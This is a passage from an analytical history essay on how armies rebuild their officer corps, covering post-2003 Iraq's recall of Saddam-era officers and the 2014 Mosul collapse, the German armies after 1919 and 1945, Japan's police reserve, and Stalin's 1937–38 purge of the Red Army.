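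SIGIR's auditors advised caution about all the personnel numbers. The payroll included men who were on leave, absent without permission, wounded or dead, because families needed the pay or medical care. The Pentagon had earlier estimated that only half to two-thirds of the soldiers on the rolls were present at any time, and the training command put the figure at 70% on one day in April 2008. In January 2008 about 197,000 people were listed as trained for the Defence Ministry's forces, which had only 181,000 members, because the list included people no longer serving. It also included any officer who had finished his training under Saddam, even if he knew nothing of the new army's methods.

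Even the more favourable figures show an army with too few officers for its size. According to the January 2009 report, the army had 107% of its authorised number of soldiers but only 70% of its authorised number of officers. The average officer was therefore responsible for about 50% more soldiers than planned.

Estimates of how long the gap would last were similar. Gaub writes that it would not close until at least 2018. In January 2008 James Dubik, the American general in charge of training, told a House committee that gaps in leadership would affect the Iraqi forces for at least a decade. These are probably one estimate, since Gaub's source is a Pentagon report published two months after Dubik's testimony. A decade is still a sensible figure for the middle ranks, because on the American promotion timetable a lieutenant commissioned in 2008 would have become a major between 2017 and 2019.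 Iraq's chief of staff, Babaker Zebari, was a little more pessimistic, saying in 2010 that the army would not be ready to take over until 2020.

### Calling back Saddam's officers

The government could not wait ten years, so it recalled officers from the old army. According to Gaub, about 70% of the new army's officers, and almost every general, had served under Saddam.

American figures from early 2008 also suggest that the army relied heavily on recalled officers. SIGIR reported that the army was short of 3,900 officers and that the Defence Ministry had brought back about 10,100 former ones. If the shortage was 27% of the posts, as the March figure implies, the army had about 14,400 officer posts and had filled about 10,500. The number recalled was therefore almost as large as the number serving. That proportion is higher than Gaub's 70%, probably because the 10,100 covered the entire ministry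 and included some who had since left or been killed. By either figure, the army would have had few officers above the rank of lieutenant without recalls.

In June 2007, just after handing the training command to Dubik, Dempsey warned a House subcommittee that the supply of officers to recall was shrinking. The new army was less than four years old, so almost anyone qualified to run a battalion's operations had to have learned the job elsewhere, usually in Saddam's army.

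The supply of former officers lasted longer than Dempsey's warning suggested. The Department of Defense reported in June 2008 that 1,761 more had rejoined in one quarter. One reason may be that the size of the pool depended partly on politics. In January 2008 the Iraqi parliament passed a law that softened some de-Baathification rules, and the army's headquarters was seeking out former officers. Dempsey may still have been right, because he was talking about qualified officers in the middle ranks, and the Pentagon's totals do not separate majors from lieutenants.

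Recall worked less well for sergeants. In June 2008 the Iraqi Defence Ministry expected 13,000 more of them to rejoin, but by the end of July only 4,094 had rejoined since the start of the year. StrategyPage's explanation is that Iraq had no tradition of giving sergeants real responsibility, so foreign trainers had to start from scratch. If so, few of the men available for recall had ever done the job as the new army defined it.

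The army therefore had to train most of its sergeants. Its schools produced 9,251 between January and July 2008, more than twice as many as it recalled. The best 10% of each class of new recruits went straight from basic training to a corporals' course and gained the rank after a few months in uniform. The course had produced just over 4,000 corporals by July. For officers, the headquarters waived the minimum times for promotion and sped up commissions for university graduates. These measures filled posts sooner, but with less experienced people.

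Recalled men also competed with recruits for training places. About 70,000 soldiers finished basic training in 2008, against a goal of 114,600. The shortfall was mainly due to a lack of money, but the government had ruled that former members of the security forces could not share a training base with new recruits, so space used for one group was unavailable to the other.

The air force had a different problem, because its pilots had lost their skills before Bremer dissolved it. It had been more or less grounded from 1991 to 2005, so recalling former pilots would restore their rank and general knowledge more readily than their flying skills. The January 2009 report found that the few remaining mid-career pilots lacked flying experience, that more than half of all pilots would reach retirement age before 2020, and that the air force would be short of senior leaders in ten years.

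### What the old officers could not bring back

Recalling officers from the old army could supply brigade commanders but could not restore the ministry above them. The new Ministry of Defence had no institutional memory. Its American founders had staffed it without consulting Iraqis, and Iraqi leaders felt no ownership of it. Five years later it still had fewer than 300 people handling contracts, and the Pentagon found that many of them were not trained to write one. The minister and the prime minister personally approved most spending, which slowed the purchases the ministry could afford. Money for new units was also short.

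The officer corps was also split between old and new officers, in what Gaub calls a "generational sandwich". The recalled officers were concentrated at the rank of colonel and above, were mostly Sunni, and had trained in a Baathist army modelled on Soviet lines. The junior and middle-ranking officers were younger and American-trained, and at least half of them were Shia.

Younger and older officers had learned different ways of fighting. American instructors taught junior leaders to decide for themselves how to reach a given goal, and the younger officers took to this. The older officers had fought Iran in the 1980s and the American-led coalition in 1991, in an army that had rigid hierarchies, used artillery heavily and received little feedback from below. A lieutenant who used his initiative could have a colonel who regarded this as disobedience.

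More schooling might have narrowed the difference, but the schools for senior officers came last. In 2008 the course that prepared junior officers for staff work had 64 students, in an army with more than 200 battalion, brigade and division headquarters. The colleges for the highest ranks opened only in 2011, and few senior officers attended the defence college. When the navy sent officers to Britain, the junior ones tended to do well, but the senior ones fell short because the courses assumed knowledge they did not have.

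Sectarian politics widened the split. To reduce the Sunni majority among senior officers, the army promoted Shia officers quickly and lowered entry standards for them, which led Sunni officers to doubt their Shia colleagues' merit. An Iraqi colonel told the International Crisis Group that some Sunni officers were pretending to be Shia. The recalled officers also resented the dissolution as a national humiliation and distrusted the politicians who now gave them orders. Many reverted to the harsh discipline and centralized decision-making they had known under Saddam.

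Gaub blames the recalled officers for much of this, and also for corruption. But without them, the army of 2006 or 2007 would have had hardly any colonels. They had expertise that Iraq could not get any other way, and many of the problems they brought might have been smaller if they had returned in 2003 to units and a ministry they knew.

### The collapse at Mosul

In June 2014 Islamic State captured Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city, with a force far smaller than the garrison, and four well-armed army divisions disintegrated. Commanders blamed politicians for a lack of guidance and money, while politicians blamed commanders for corruption, absenteeism, bad training and poor cohesion. Gaub thinks both were right, but that the main cause was their relationship, above all Maliki's personal control of the army.

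Maliki feared a coup with good reason, as Iraq had been through six coups and countercoups and seven failed attempts since independence in 1932. He mainly used the Office of the Commander in Chief to bypass the Defence Ministry, sometimes telephoning officers directly. He appointed commanders without parliament's approval by calling the appointments temporary. He forced experienced commanders aside, dismissed officers who had tried to curb Shia militias, and brought people with little or no military training into the officer corps as informants. He had already replaced the Kurdish officers in Mosul's two divisions with loyalists. Nobody staged a coup, and in that sense the measures worked.

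Corruption had emptied many units before the attack. Haider al-Abadi, who succeeded Maliki in September 2014, announced in November that investigators had found 50,000 soldiers who existed only on the payroll. SIGIR's auditors had described the same problem six years earlier, when American officials hoped a new computer system would remove such names.

Quotas did harm too, though Gaub does not think they are always a problem. The army recruited its divisions locally, so one community dominated many of them, and political parties gained influence over several. A unit's religious makeup did not reliably predict how it would fight. Mostly Shia units had collapsed in largely Shia Basra in 2008. Gaub argues that a unit's cohesion depended more on whether the local population supported the campaign, and much of Mosul's population did not support it.

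The army's lost experience must have played some part. On the American promotion timetable, a lieutenant commissioned in 2004 would have become a major between 2013 and 2015, so the first mid-grade leaders developed by the new army were only just reaching that level when Islamic State attacked. The shortage of experienced officers also left Maliki with many posts to fill, which probably made it easier for him to appoint favourites.

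But inexperience does not explain why the senior commanders failed, since the recalled officers were concentrated in the highest ranks. The timing does not fit either. In March 2008, when the army was younger and very short of leaders, it moved nearly a division of soldiers to Basra in less than a week. Some units fought badly, but the army and its American allies regained control of the city. By 2014 the officers had six more years of service, but they no longer had American advisers, aircraft and supplies, which had left with the last American troops in December 2011.

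In September 2014 Dempsey, by then America's most senior military officer, judged that about half of Iraq's combat brigades were reputable partners and that the others suffered from infiltration, bad leadership and sectarianism. His assessment also points to politics. All these brigades came from the same rushed expansion, so general inexperience cannot explain the difference between them.

Gaub's emphasis on Maliki therefore seems right, although she may give the American withdrawal too little of the blame. The dissolution of 2003 contributed less directly, by producing a ministry too new and too weak to resist a prime minister who wanted to run the army himself. This argument has limits, because the old ministry had not restrained Saddam either. The Iraqi parliament's inquiry held 30 senior officials responsible, including Maliki, Zebari and the commander of the land forces.

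### The Counter Terrorism Service

One Iraqi force, the Counter Terrorism Service, held together in 2014. American special forces had begun building what became the service soon after the invasion, and they kept it small. In September 2008 its special operations brigade had 4,160 members, about one for every 40 soldiers in the regular army.

Iraq's counter-terrorism force selected its people far more strictly than the army did. According to *9010 Report to Congress Dec 08*, more than half of candidates failed the three-week selection course. The top 10% of those who passed took an eight-week course and joined the main counter-terrorism battalion. The next 20% took a six-week commando course, and the rest went to support units. Most recruits had no military experience. Shia, Sunni and Kurdish tribal leaders nominated them, and the brigade was 61% Shia, 24% Sunni and 12% Kurdish, close to the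 make-up of the country.

Americans also stayed with the force after its training ended. They advised it at every level, from the brigade up to the bureau that oversaw it, and in late 2008 American and Iraqi soldiers still went on raids together. The regular army received less intensive support. In mid-2008 it had 176 adviser teams, too few for every battalion and higher headquarters to have one, and a team of about ten people assigned to a battalion advised hundreds of soldiers.

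The special forces were also short of leaders. At the end of 2008 they had filled only 56% of their officer posts and 49% of their sergeant posts, both worse than the army's figures in the same report. The sergeants learned on the job. So a force can be good with many of its leadership posts empty, provided it is small and works beside experienced people for years. For the Iraqi force, most of those people were Americans, who in effect served as its mid-grade leaders while it developed its own.

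How much of this success came from mentoring is hard to say, because the force also had first choice of recruits and better equipment. Maliki moved its headquarters under his own office and used the force against his opponents, and Iraqis nicknamed it "Fedayeen Maliki", after Saddam's paramilitaries. But it stayed intact when Mosul fell, and it led the recapture of Ramadi in 2015 and much of the fighting to retake Mosul in 2016 and 2017. The Pentagon put its battle losses in Mosul at 40%. By using its best force as ordinary infantry, the government lost soldiers who would take years to replace.

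### The militias of 2014

The other force that helped stop Islamic State took weeks to raise. On 13 June 2014, three days after Mosul fell, Grand Ayatollah Ali al-Sistani, Iraq's leading Shia cleric, called on Iraqis to volunteer. Tens of thousands did, and many of them joined militias that the government grouped as the Popular Mobilisation Forces.

These militias could absorb so many men because they already had leaders. Iraqi exiles had formed the Badr Organisation in Iran in the 1980s to fight Saddam. Other militias had fought the Americans after 2003. Each had a cadre of commanders, instructors and men who had served together, and the volunteers filled the ranks around it. Iran supplied weapons and advisers. Recruiting the volunteers took weeks in 2014, but the cadres had taken from several years to three decades to form.

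In November 2016 the Iraqi parliament made the Popular Mobilisation Forces part of the state's armed forces, with government salaries, but the main militias kept their commanders, their political parties and in several cases their ties to Iran. A government short of leaders can use those of existing armed groups, but those leaders will still have a large say in whom the force obeys.

Iraq had already seen a milder version of this. From late 2006 the Americans backed local volunteers, mostly Sunni at first, who guarded their own neighbourhoods against al-Qaeda. By June 2008 these volunteers, known as the Sons of Iraq, numbered 103,000. The Department of Defense credited them with much of the improvement in security, and urged the Iraqi government to move faster in hiring them into its forces or training them for civilian work. Local men needed little training to guard streets they knew, but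 the government still had to decide whether to trust them with permanent posts.

### The army in 2025 and 2026

Abadi abolished Maliki's Office of the Commander in Chief. More than 300 officers had lost their posts for dereliction of duty, while lower-ranking officers who had deserted received pardons if they came back. The Americans returned to train the army on a large scale. The army recaptured the last of Islamic State's territory in Iraq by the end of 2017, fighting alongside the militias and Kurdish forces with American air support.

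The second American departure was slower than the first. In September 2024 Washington and Baghdad announced that the coalition's military mission in Iraq would end within a year, with some forces staying until September 2026 to support operations in Syria. In January 2026 the Iraqi army took over Ain al-Asad, a large air base in western Iraq that American troops had used for years. By then Islamic State in Iraq was down to scattered cells and was much weaker than when it took Mosul.

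American inspectors reported in 2025 that Iraqi forces still had trouble with fire support, intelligence and logistics. The Pentagon had listed much the same weaknesses in 2008. These capabilities depend on technical specialists, maintenance and a ministry that can buy spare parts on time, and Iraq has found them harder to rebuild than infantry battalions.

The militias remained a rival centre of power. The 2023 budget provided for about 238,000 members of the Popular Mobilisation Forces, more than the Defence Ministry had employed in 2008. In August 2025 a bill that would have strengthened their legal position stalled in parliament after American objections.

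The shortage of senior officers should by now be easing as officers trained since 2003 gain seniority. A lieutenant who graduated from an Iraqi academy in 2004 had 22 years of service in 2026, about as many as an American officer has on becoming a colonel. A major whom Bremer dismissed at 35 was 58, well past the age at which most American career officers have retired. After two rounds of American training and a war that nearly brought down the state, Iraq could in principle, for the first time since 2003, fill its brigade commands with officers who had spent their whole careers in the new army.

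## Germany: a small army kept in 1919, no army kept in 1945

After Germany lost the First World War, the victors let it keep a small professional army, which became the cadre for Hitler's army. After it lost the Second, they abolished its armed forces, and West Germany had no army until 1955. Both times, German governments later wanted a large army quickly, which makes it possible to compare keeping a core with keeping nothing.

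### The army of 100,000

The Treaty of Versailles gave Germany until 31 March 1920 to cut its army to 100,000 men, including at most 4,000 officers (*Effectives and cadres of the German Army*, US State Department, Office of the Historian). It also abolished the General Staff and conscription, and banned an air force (*Part V of the Versailles Treaty*, 1919, Nuremberg Trials Project). The treaty required soldiers to serve for 12 years and officers for 25, so that Germany could not build up a reserve by passing large numbers of men through the ranks.

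The wartime army had 227,081 officers, of whom 38,118 were career officers, according to Richhardt's *Auswahl und Ausbildung junger Offiziere 1930–1945* (2002), a history of how the German forces chose and trained junior officers. The new army could keep about one career officer in ten. General Hans von Seeckt, who did most to shape it, wanted to keep staff officers. He thought officers who had only led troops at the front were unsuitable for building a new army, and they were dismissed first. The army lost many experienced combat leaders, but it kept people who knew how to plan for and move large formations, skills that officers had little chance to learn in a force of 100,000 men.

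These staff officers carried on much of the General Staff's work in a department called the Troop Office. The office trained their successors as "leaders' assistants", in courses that took a definite form in 1926. The army also secretly trained pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union. From the autumn of 1932, it ran three courses for General Staff officers before the War Academy reopened in October 1935.

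The army trained soldiers at every level to do the job of the rank above. A private could serve as a sergeant, and a good sergeant could, if necessary, serve as an officer. A future lieutenant trained for about four years. The army also worked to preserve what it had learned in the war. *Transformation of the German Reichsheer*, an American thesis on the interwar army, calls it the only major combatant to study the war's tactical and operational lessons thoroughly and systematically, and argues that the resulting doctrine and training laid the foundation for the later expansion.

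The small army could be very selective. In 1929 about 1,600 young men applied for 189 places as officer candidates. Regimental commanders chose the candidates, as they had under the Kaiser, and by 1926 nearly half of the officers were sons of officers. Few officers felt any attachment to the new republic. When Paul Löbe, the Social Democratic president of parliament, proposed putting selection under parliamentary control in 1926, the head of the Troop Office treated this as an attack on the army's "vital nerve". A cadre passes on its members' loyalties along with their skills, and the republic never gained much influence over who joined this one.

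### Expansion from 1933 to 1939

In May 1933, three months after Hitler became chancellor, the army had 3,858 officers, not counting a few hundred specialists and officials. They included 48 generals, 704 majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels, and 1,152 captains. That December a German report quoted the French ambassador, André François-Poncet, as saying that Germany would need at least six years to train officers for an army of 250,000. Richhardt observes that Germany trained officers for an army of 2.5 million in those six years.

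The ambassador's estimate was reasonable for its time. German planners were working on an army of 300,000, and their first schedule for its officers ran to 1942. They had wanted 7% of the army to be officers, or 21,000. The ministry settled for 4%, which still took the schedule to 1940. Neither the ambassador nor the planners allowed for how far the army would lower its standards.

The number of soldiers grew much faster than the number of officers. By October 1934 the army had 240,000 men, more than twice the treaty limit, but only 5,202 officers. Officers had fallen from nearly 4% of the army to just over 2%. Hitler reintroduced conscription in March 1935 and set a new target of 36 divisions and 550,000 men. The table gives Richhardt's figures for career officers in the three junior ranks.

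| Date | Lieutenants | First lieutenants | Captains |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1932 | 638 | 1,275 | 1,097 |
| February 1935 | 596 | 1,421 | 2,049 |
| October 1935 | 1,031 | 1,704 | 2,325 |
| October 1936 | 2,366 | 1,504 | 2,466 |
| October 1937 | 3,592 | 1,637 | 2,614 |
| October 1938 | 8,263 | 2,049 | 6,192 |
| August 1939 | 6,061 | 3,176 | 6,232 |

The jump in 1938 is suspicious because an army can't train 3,500 captains in a year. Austrian officers account for some of it. The rest may come from a change in counting, since Richhardt took the figures for 1935 to 1937 from a different work, and in December 1937 the army merged several thousand older, recalled officers into its active officer corps. The figures for 1932 to 1937 are more informative, and show the number of lieutenants growing more than fivefold while the number of first lieutenants barely changed. Richhardt calls this a wasp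 waist and says it later made battalion commanders hard to find.

The army looked for officers almost everywhere. It promoted 400 sergeants in the autumn of 1934, and many of them commanded companies and battalions well, as they had been trained to do. It took about 2,500 officers from the militarised police and added 1,600 of the Austrian army's 3,100 in 1938. It accepted some candidates who had not finished secondary school, and in 1936 it invited men it had turned down in 1934 to apply again.

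Recalling veterans of the First World War was less successful. The army took back 800 of them on probation and later raised the number to 1,800. These men had been out of uniform for up to 17 years. Many soon commanded a company or battalion, and had to learn modern methods while teaching their soldiers. Until they caught up, they taught what they remembered, including a lot of parade-ground drill. Richhardt concludes that they took years to relieve the pressure on training. Other veterans, who were too old or unfit for field units, were useful sooner. The army had 3,073 of these "supplementary officers" in 1935 and 6,009 in 1939, and put them in staffs and offices so that younger men could go to the troops.

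In April 1938 Germany still had too few qualified instructors for its recruits. It had asked former regular officers living abroad to come home, and about 2,500 were expected to do so, according to *German Army* (1938), a report from the Daily Telegraph's Berlin correspondent in a New Zealand newspaper, the Manawatu Standard.

The army also cut the training of new officers from four years to two, mostly by reducing their time with the troops. It opened more specialised schools to compensate, but Richhardt thinks these produced officers who were good at one job and of little use in others. Promotion sped up as well. The average officer became a captain at 34 and a half in 1930 and at 26 in 1936. One officer who umpired exercises reported that the new officers were badly trained, and his report reached the army's commander-in-chief, Werner von Fritsch.

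The personnel office had warned against expanding so fast. In June 1936 the General Staff calculated that by 1941 a peacetime army of 763,000 would need about 33,950 officers but have 20,800, and that the gap would not close until 1950, 17 years after the expansion began. The size of the gap depends on what share of an army must be officers. Richhardt notes that the modern German army manages with 3%. At that rate the army of 1941 would have been about 2,000 officers short instead of 13,000.

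By the end of 1939 the army had 89,075 officers, 23 times as many as in 1933, and more than half were reservists. It conquered Poland in 1939 and France in 1940, so the lower standards evidently did not cripple it at first. The cadre kept after 1919 is probably much of the reason. Around four in five of the generals who commanded German army corps in the war had stayed in the small army after 1919, so the hastily trained lieutenants served under people who had spent 15 years preparing to run a larger one.

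### No army from 1945 to 1955

The Allies disbanded the Wehrmacht, Nazi Germany's armed forces, after its surrender in May 1945. They meant to keep Germany disarmed. Zeitgeschichte-online, a German website for contemporary history, describes a ten-year break followed by a new army with obvious links to the old one in its people and culture.

Some former officers kept in practice during the break because the Americans employed them. *Von der Wehrmacht zur Bundeswehr* (Molt 2007), a study of who joined the new forces, describes several such groups. Reinhard Gehlen, who had run army intelligence on the eastern front, rebuilt an intelligence service with American support and filled it with former colleagues. Franz Halder, a former chief of the General Staff, led a team that wrote studies of the war for the US Army, and Vice Admiral Friedrich Ruge led a similar one for the US Navy. Other veterans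 worked in labour units attached to the Allied armies. Many members of the Federal Border Guard, founded in 1951, also transferred to the army later. Nobody had set up these bodies as a cadre, and they were far too small to replace one, but they kept some experienced staff officers together and easy to find.

The outbreak of the Korean War in June 1950 made the Western Allies want German soldiers again. Bald, a historian of the West German army, writes that Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's security adviser got Allied permission in early August to consult experts from the old Wehrmacht. By 10 August three former generals, Hermann Foertsch, Adolf Heusinger and Hans Speidel, had given Adenauer a paper on how to defend West Germany.

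In October 15 former officers met in secret at Himmerod abbey in the Eifel hills and wrote a fuller plan. The Himmerod memorandum proposed an army of 250,000 men in 12 armoured divisions, with air and naval forces to support it, ready by the autumn of 1952. The officers also set political conditions, including that the Allies release German soldiers convicted of war crimes and that the government restore the reputation of those who had served. Another part of the memorandum, written mostly by a former major, Wolf von Baudissin, said that the new army should be loyal to democracy and treat its soldiers as citizens. The officers knew that Adenauer could not build an army without people like them, which gave them a strong bargaining position.

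The 1952 date passed while Western governments argued over whether German troops should belong to a joint European army. The French parliament rejected that idea in 1954, and West Germany joined NATO in May 1955. On 12 November that year, the defence minister, Theodor Blank, swore in the first 101 volunteers. They wore and carried surplus American kit, according to *Bundeswehr at 70* (2025) on the military history blog Last Stand on Zombie Island. The first training units started work in January 1956.

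### Screening the old officers

Parliament wanted some control over which officers came back. A law of July 1955 set up an independent board, the Personalgutachterausschuss, to examine candidates for the rank of colonel and above. The board took two years to examine about 600 of them. The Bundeswehr, as the new armed forces were called, says on its website that the board reviewed all officers and interviewed the senior ones in person. Molt, however, says that the board could not possibly have checked thousands of junior officers in the time available, and that the ministry's recruiting organisation dealt with them instead.

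The board itself complained to parliament in its *Tätigkeitsbericht des Personalgutachterausschusses für die Streitkräfte* (1957) that democratic selection and social openness had counted for too little in hiring officers. Old comrades often decided who got in, and candidates invited by the ministry fared much better than those who applied. Still, the ministry turned many people away. Of the 37,082 former officers and officer candidates who applied, it judged 18,770 suitable, and it had hired about half of those by 1957.

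West Germany screened its colonels one by one, whereas the occupation authority in Iraq, under Order 2, presumed that every colonel was a senior Baathist. Screening a few hundred people took two years, the same two years in which the army most needed commanders. A government with 10,000 colonels to check would need a much larger screening board or a cruder test.

### A plan for 1959

The government promised NATO 500,000 men. Under the plan, the army would have 12 fully equipped divisions and up to 400,000 soldiers by January 1959, and the air force and navy would supply the other 100,000 a year later. According to the Bundeswehr's website, the force did not reach 500,000 until the end of the 1960s, nearly ten years late.

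A lack of leaders was only one of the reasons. By 1957 the new forces were also short of weapons, clothing and barracks, and Molt mostly blames the government, which had provided too little money and no clear strategy. The economy was booming, so young men could find better-paid work. The forces had received 265,000 applications by the end of 1956, including 175,000 from former soldiers, but only a third of the former soldiers were still fit to serve.

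Nearly all of the early officers had served in the Wehrmacht. The forces hired 8,140 former Wehrmacht officers in 1955 and 1956 and 1,560 in 1957. The yearly number then fell steadily to 26 in 1963, for a total of 13,438. Molt notes that other works give 12,360. That figure usually refers to 1959, when West Germany had 14,900 career officers, so 83% of them would have been former Wehrmacht officers. Molt's own numbers add up to 11,970 by the end of that year, which is fairly close. The defence ministry's guidance on military tradition, *Ergaenzende Hinweise Traditionserlass* (2024), puts the number of former Wehrmacht soldiers of all ranks at about 40,000. If so, more than 25,000 of them were not officers, and many of those were presumably sergeants.

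### Why recall still worked after ten years

Some 18 million men had served in the Wehrmacht, and the war had forced it to commission huge numbers of officers. West Germany needed fewer than 14,000 of these officers, so it could reject half the applicants and still fill its senior posts. Iraq's recalled officers came from a much smaller army.

Most of the useful officers were also young enough to serve. The largest group was born between 1913 and 1920, which made them 36 to 43 in 1956. The ministry set an upper age of 40 for company commanders, 45 for battalion commanders and 50 for regimental commanders, so everyone in this group was young enough to command a battalion. By 1966 all of them would have been too old to command a battalion, and by 1971 too old to command a regiment.

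Allied help made up for much of what the veterans did not know. American advisers came with the American equipment, and pilots who had last flown propeller aircraft in 1945 had to retrain for jets, some in the United States and Canada. Molt writes that many older officers knew tactics and leadership well but had little grasp of modern technology and logistics. The veterans recalled to service in the 1930s had similar gaps in their knowledge but no foreign help in filling them.

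The recall of the 1950s may also look better because there were no serving officers to compare the returning ones with. In 1935 the army's personnel office judged returning captains against the carefully trained officers of the small army and found that they fell short, but in 1956 a post without a returning captain would usually have stayed empty.

Recalling former officers gave the Bundeswehr enough majors and colonels but not enough young platoon leaders and company commanders. This was because people born between about 1928 and 1937, whom Germans called the white cohorts, had been too young for the war and had not faced conscription afterwards. In some of these year groups, up to 80% of the officer posts were vacant. The army gave those who did join a shortened 18-month course and promoted them quickly, which caused resentment among other officers.

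Iraq's army had the opposite problem, a shortage above the rank of lieutenant. The difference comes from how long the interruption lasted. After a short interruption, an army has plenty of people to recall but too few new officers to promote into their places. After a long one, the youngest people it can recall are already middle-aged, and the gap left by the missing age groups moves up through the ranks as the new officers get older.

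### Japan's National Police Reserve

Japan at first tried to manage without its old officers. In July 1950, with American troops leaving for Korea, General Douglas MacArthur told the Japanese government to set up a National Police Reserve of 75,000 men. It was in effect an army, with American weapons and instructors. It initially excluded former career officers of the imperial forces, whom the occupation had barred from public posts. Senior commands went to police officials and other civil servants, who could run an organisation but had never commanded troops in battle. In 1951, as the occupation lifted the bans, the force began admitting former regular officers, starting with the youngest, and by 1952 it was taking a few colonels. It became the Ground Self-Defense Force in 1954. The force had kept the old officers out for only about a year, even though its American advisers could do much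 of their work.

### Cadre and abolition compared

The German army that kept a cadre after 1919 grew from 100,000 men to well over two million in about six years. West Germany, which had no cadre to build on, took roughly 13 years to bring its forces to 500,000. The cadre does not explain the whole difference, because the two governments also wanted different things. Hitler was preparing for a war of conquest, put rearmament ahead of almost everything else and could ignore parliament. West Germany was a democracy with a suspicious public, and it could rearm more slowly because it had American, British and French troops on its soil, backed by American nuclear weapons.

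The results are also hard to compare. The army of 1939 went to war almost at once, so its strengths and weaknesses are well known. The Bundeswehr did not fight during the Cold War, so nobody knows how its ageing majors and quickly trained lieutenants would have done against the Soviet army.

The two cases are connected. The Bundeswehr's officers over 50 had learned their profession in the small army of the 1920s, and Molt says that their experience of training peacetime recruits was particularly useful in 1956. The younger officers were trained during the expansion that the small army had made possible. West Germany kept no army after 1945, but it inherited the people whom an earlier cadre had trained, and a country that had gone without soldiers for 30 years would have had neither group of officers.

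The evidence that keeping a cadre improves the quality of a rebuilt army is stronger than the evidence that it speeds up rebuilding. In the 1930s the men who had stayed in the army were ready to command larger formations, while those who returned after 15 years needed retraining before they were much help. Both groups had started in the same army and fought in the same war, so comparing them avoids some of the differences that weaken the comparison with 1955. However, the army had chosen which officers to keep, so some of those who stayed may have been better to begin with.

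## Officer purges in the Soviet Union, Iran and Turkey

A purge keeps a force's structure, but the Soviet Union, Iran and Turkey all struggled to replace the officers they removed. Each purge left some posts empty, put less experienced people in others, and gave the remaining officers a reason to avoid risks, all of which could weaken the force. That caution may last for as long as the officers fear their government.

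### Whom Stalin removed

On 11 June 1937 a closed Soviet court convicted Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky and seven other commanders of plotting with Germany, and the state executed them the next day. According to Whitewood (2015), in *The Great Terror*, there was no plot, and the secret police had beaten the men into confessing. A wave of arrests and dismissals followed and lasted through most of 1938.

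Archives show that the purge cost the Red Army fewer officers than historians used to think, and that the officer corps was larger. Earlier estimates put the loss as high as 50,000 of 100,000 officers. Richard Overy's history of the war, quoted in The Concord Review (2021), says that the army dismissed 34,000 officers in 1937 and 1938, and that the secret police, the NKVD, arrested 9,500 of them. By May 1940 the army had taken back 11,596, which left about 22,400 who had not returned, or 12.5% of the 179,000 officers employed in 1938. Roger Reese, a historian of the Soviet army, also puts the loss at no more than 12.5% in an article for HistoryNet.

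Overy's figure of 3.7% of officers still out of the army in 1940 is too low for his own totals and may cover only some of the dismissals. Whitewood's figure of about 35,000 arrests probably includes everyone dismissed, not just those arrested.

The average conceals large differences between ranks. Zakharov and Sonin (2025), in *The Anatomy of the Great Terror*, traced the 1,844 officers who held general-level ranks when the purge began. The table gives the share of officers with known fates who were executed, were imprisoned or died in custody. It also gives Pacific Fleet arrest figures, which Zakharov and Sonin take from an earlier study and which also cover lower ranks.

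| Group | Officers | Lost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Army: corps commander and above | 151 | 131 | 87% |
| Red Army: division commander | 440 | 274 | 62% |
| Red Army: brigade commander | 1,126 | 566 | 50% |
| Pacific Fleet: captain 1st rank and above | 34 | 29 | 85% |
| Pacific Fleet: captain 2nd rank | 98 | 60 | 61% |
| Pacific Fleet: captain 3rd rank (a major's equivalent) | 306 | 70 | 23% |
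| Pacific Fleet: captain-lieutenant | 879 | 99 | 11% |

Most majors and captains therefore survived, and the army could promote them into the vacant senior posts. But Stalin's purge was harder to reverse than most purges, because the state had executed at least 780 generals. Of the 117 generals it arrested and released without conviction, at least 95 returned to service, often in their old posts, and fought in the war.

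Junior officers had a better chance of returning. In May 1938 the NKVD arrested Lieutenant Sigismund Torgovskii as a Polish spy because he came from a formerly Russian part of Poland. He appealed and was back in the army within a year.

### How much of the shortage came from expansion

The Red Army grew from 1.3 million people in 1937 to 4.5 million in 1941. It was short of about 10,000 officers before the purge began. Reese puts the shortage at 39,100 in January 1938, 73,000 at the end of that year and 125,000 in March 1940.

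The purge explains much of the early increase in the officer shortage. Between June and December 1937 the army discharged 15,426 officers and the police arrested 2,238. If no officer appears in both figures, these losses account for about 60% of the growth in the shortage up to January. The purge's share then shrank as the army created new units. The 22,400 officers who had not returned by May 1940 equaled only 18% of that spring's shortage, so without any purge the army would still have lacked about 100,000 officers.

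The Soviet army filled posts by cutting training. Before 1937, young officers had typically spent four years at a military school. Of the 158,147 officers it commissioned in 1938 and 1939, nearly half had trained for six months or less, and most of the others had taken shortened courses of one or two years. A week before the German invasion of June 1941, the army had 439,143 officers and needed 67,000 more. Half of its officers had served two years or less, and some 19-year-old lieutenants were commanding companies or even battalions.

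Germany had also rushed its lieutenants through training, but they served under experienced generals, while Soviet lieutenants served in an army that had lost 87% of its most senior commanders.

### What the lost officers knew

Reese doubts that the purge removed the best officers. Most senior commanders had little formal military education and had risen young in the civil war of 1917 to 1922, which they fought with simple weapons. Several of the men who later beat the Germans, including Georgy Zhukov and Ivan Konev, were officers who had survived the purge. In 1938 the army also ordered that all officers with German, Polish, Latvian and various other foreign backgrounds be dismissed, whatever their ability.

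Zakharov and Sonin conclude the opposite, that Stalin was more likely to remove the abler generals. Their evidence is mainly the officers' ages. With other factors at their averages, their model gives a 40-year-old general a 66% chance of execution or imprisonment and a 60-year-old a 38% chance. They reason that the younger of two men at the same rank has risen faster and is probably more able. Younger generals also won more promotions during the war. Among 1,107 men who were generals when Germany invaded, each extra year of age lowered the chance of promotion by nearly two percentage points.

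Age is a weak measure of ability, though. Zakharov and Sonin suggest that Stalin may have seen younger men as more likely to rebel, and a general of 40 can probably endure four years of war better than one of 60. More direct signs of ability gave weaker results. Officers who had completed higher military education by 1923 faced a slightly higher risk, but the difference could be due to chance, and a decoration from the civil war years had no clear effect. Their wartime data covers the promotions and medals of individual generals, so it cannot show how a division fought under an inexperienced replacement. They describe the link with wartime performance as correlational.

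Their service records give another reason for doubt, because the median posting lasted only about 11 months and a commander and his subordinate typically worked together for 10. A general removed after less than a year with his division took less knowledge of it with him than one who had been there for three years. But the purge still removed thousands of years of general military experience. The chapter *The Red Army and the Great Purges* (2009) says that new officers outnumbered the purged ones but did not make up for the lost experience, and that the effect of the terror is extremely difficult to assess.

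Historians therefore treat the purge as one of several causes of the disasters of 1941. Reese thinks that the purge and the army's expansion together crippled its leadership, and that the speed of the German attack did the most damage. Whitewood adds the failures of Soviet intelligence and Stalin's refusal to believe that an attack was coming.

### Fear in the Red Army

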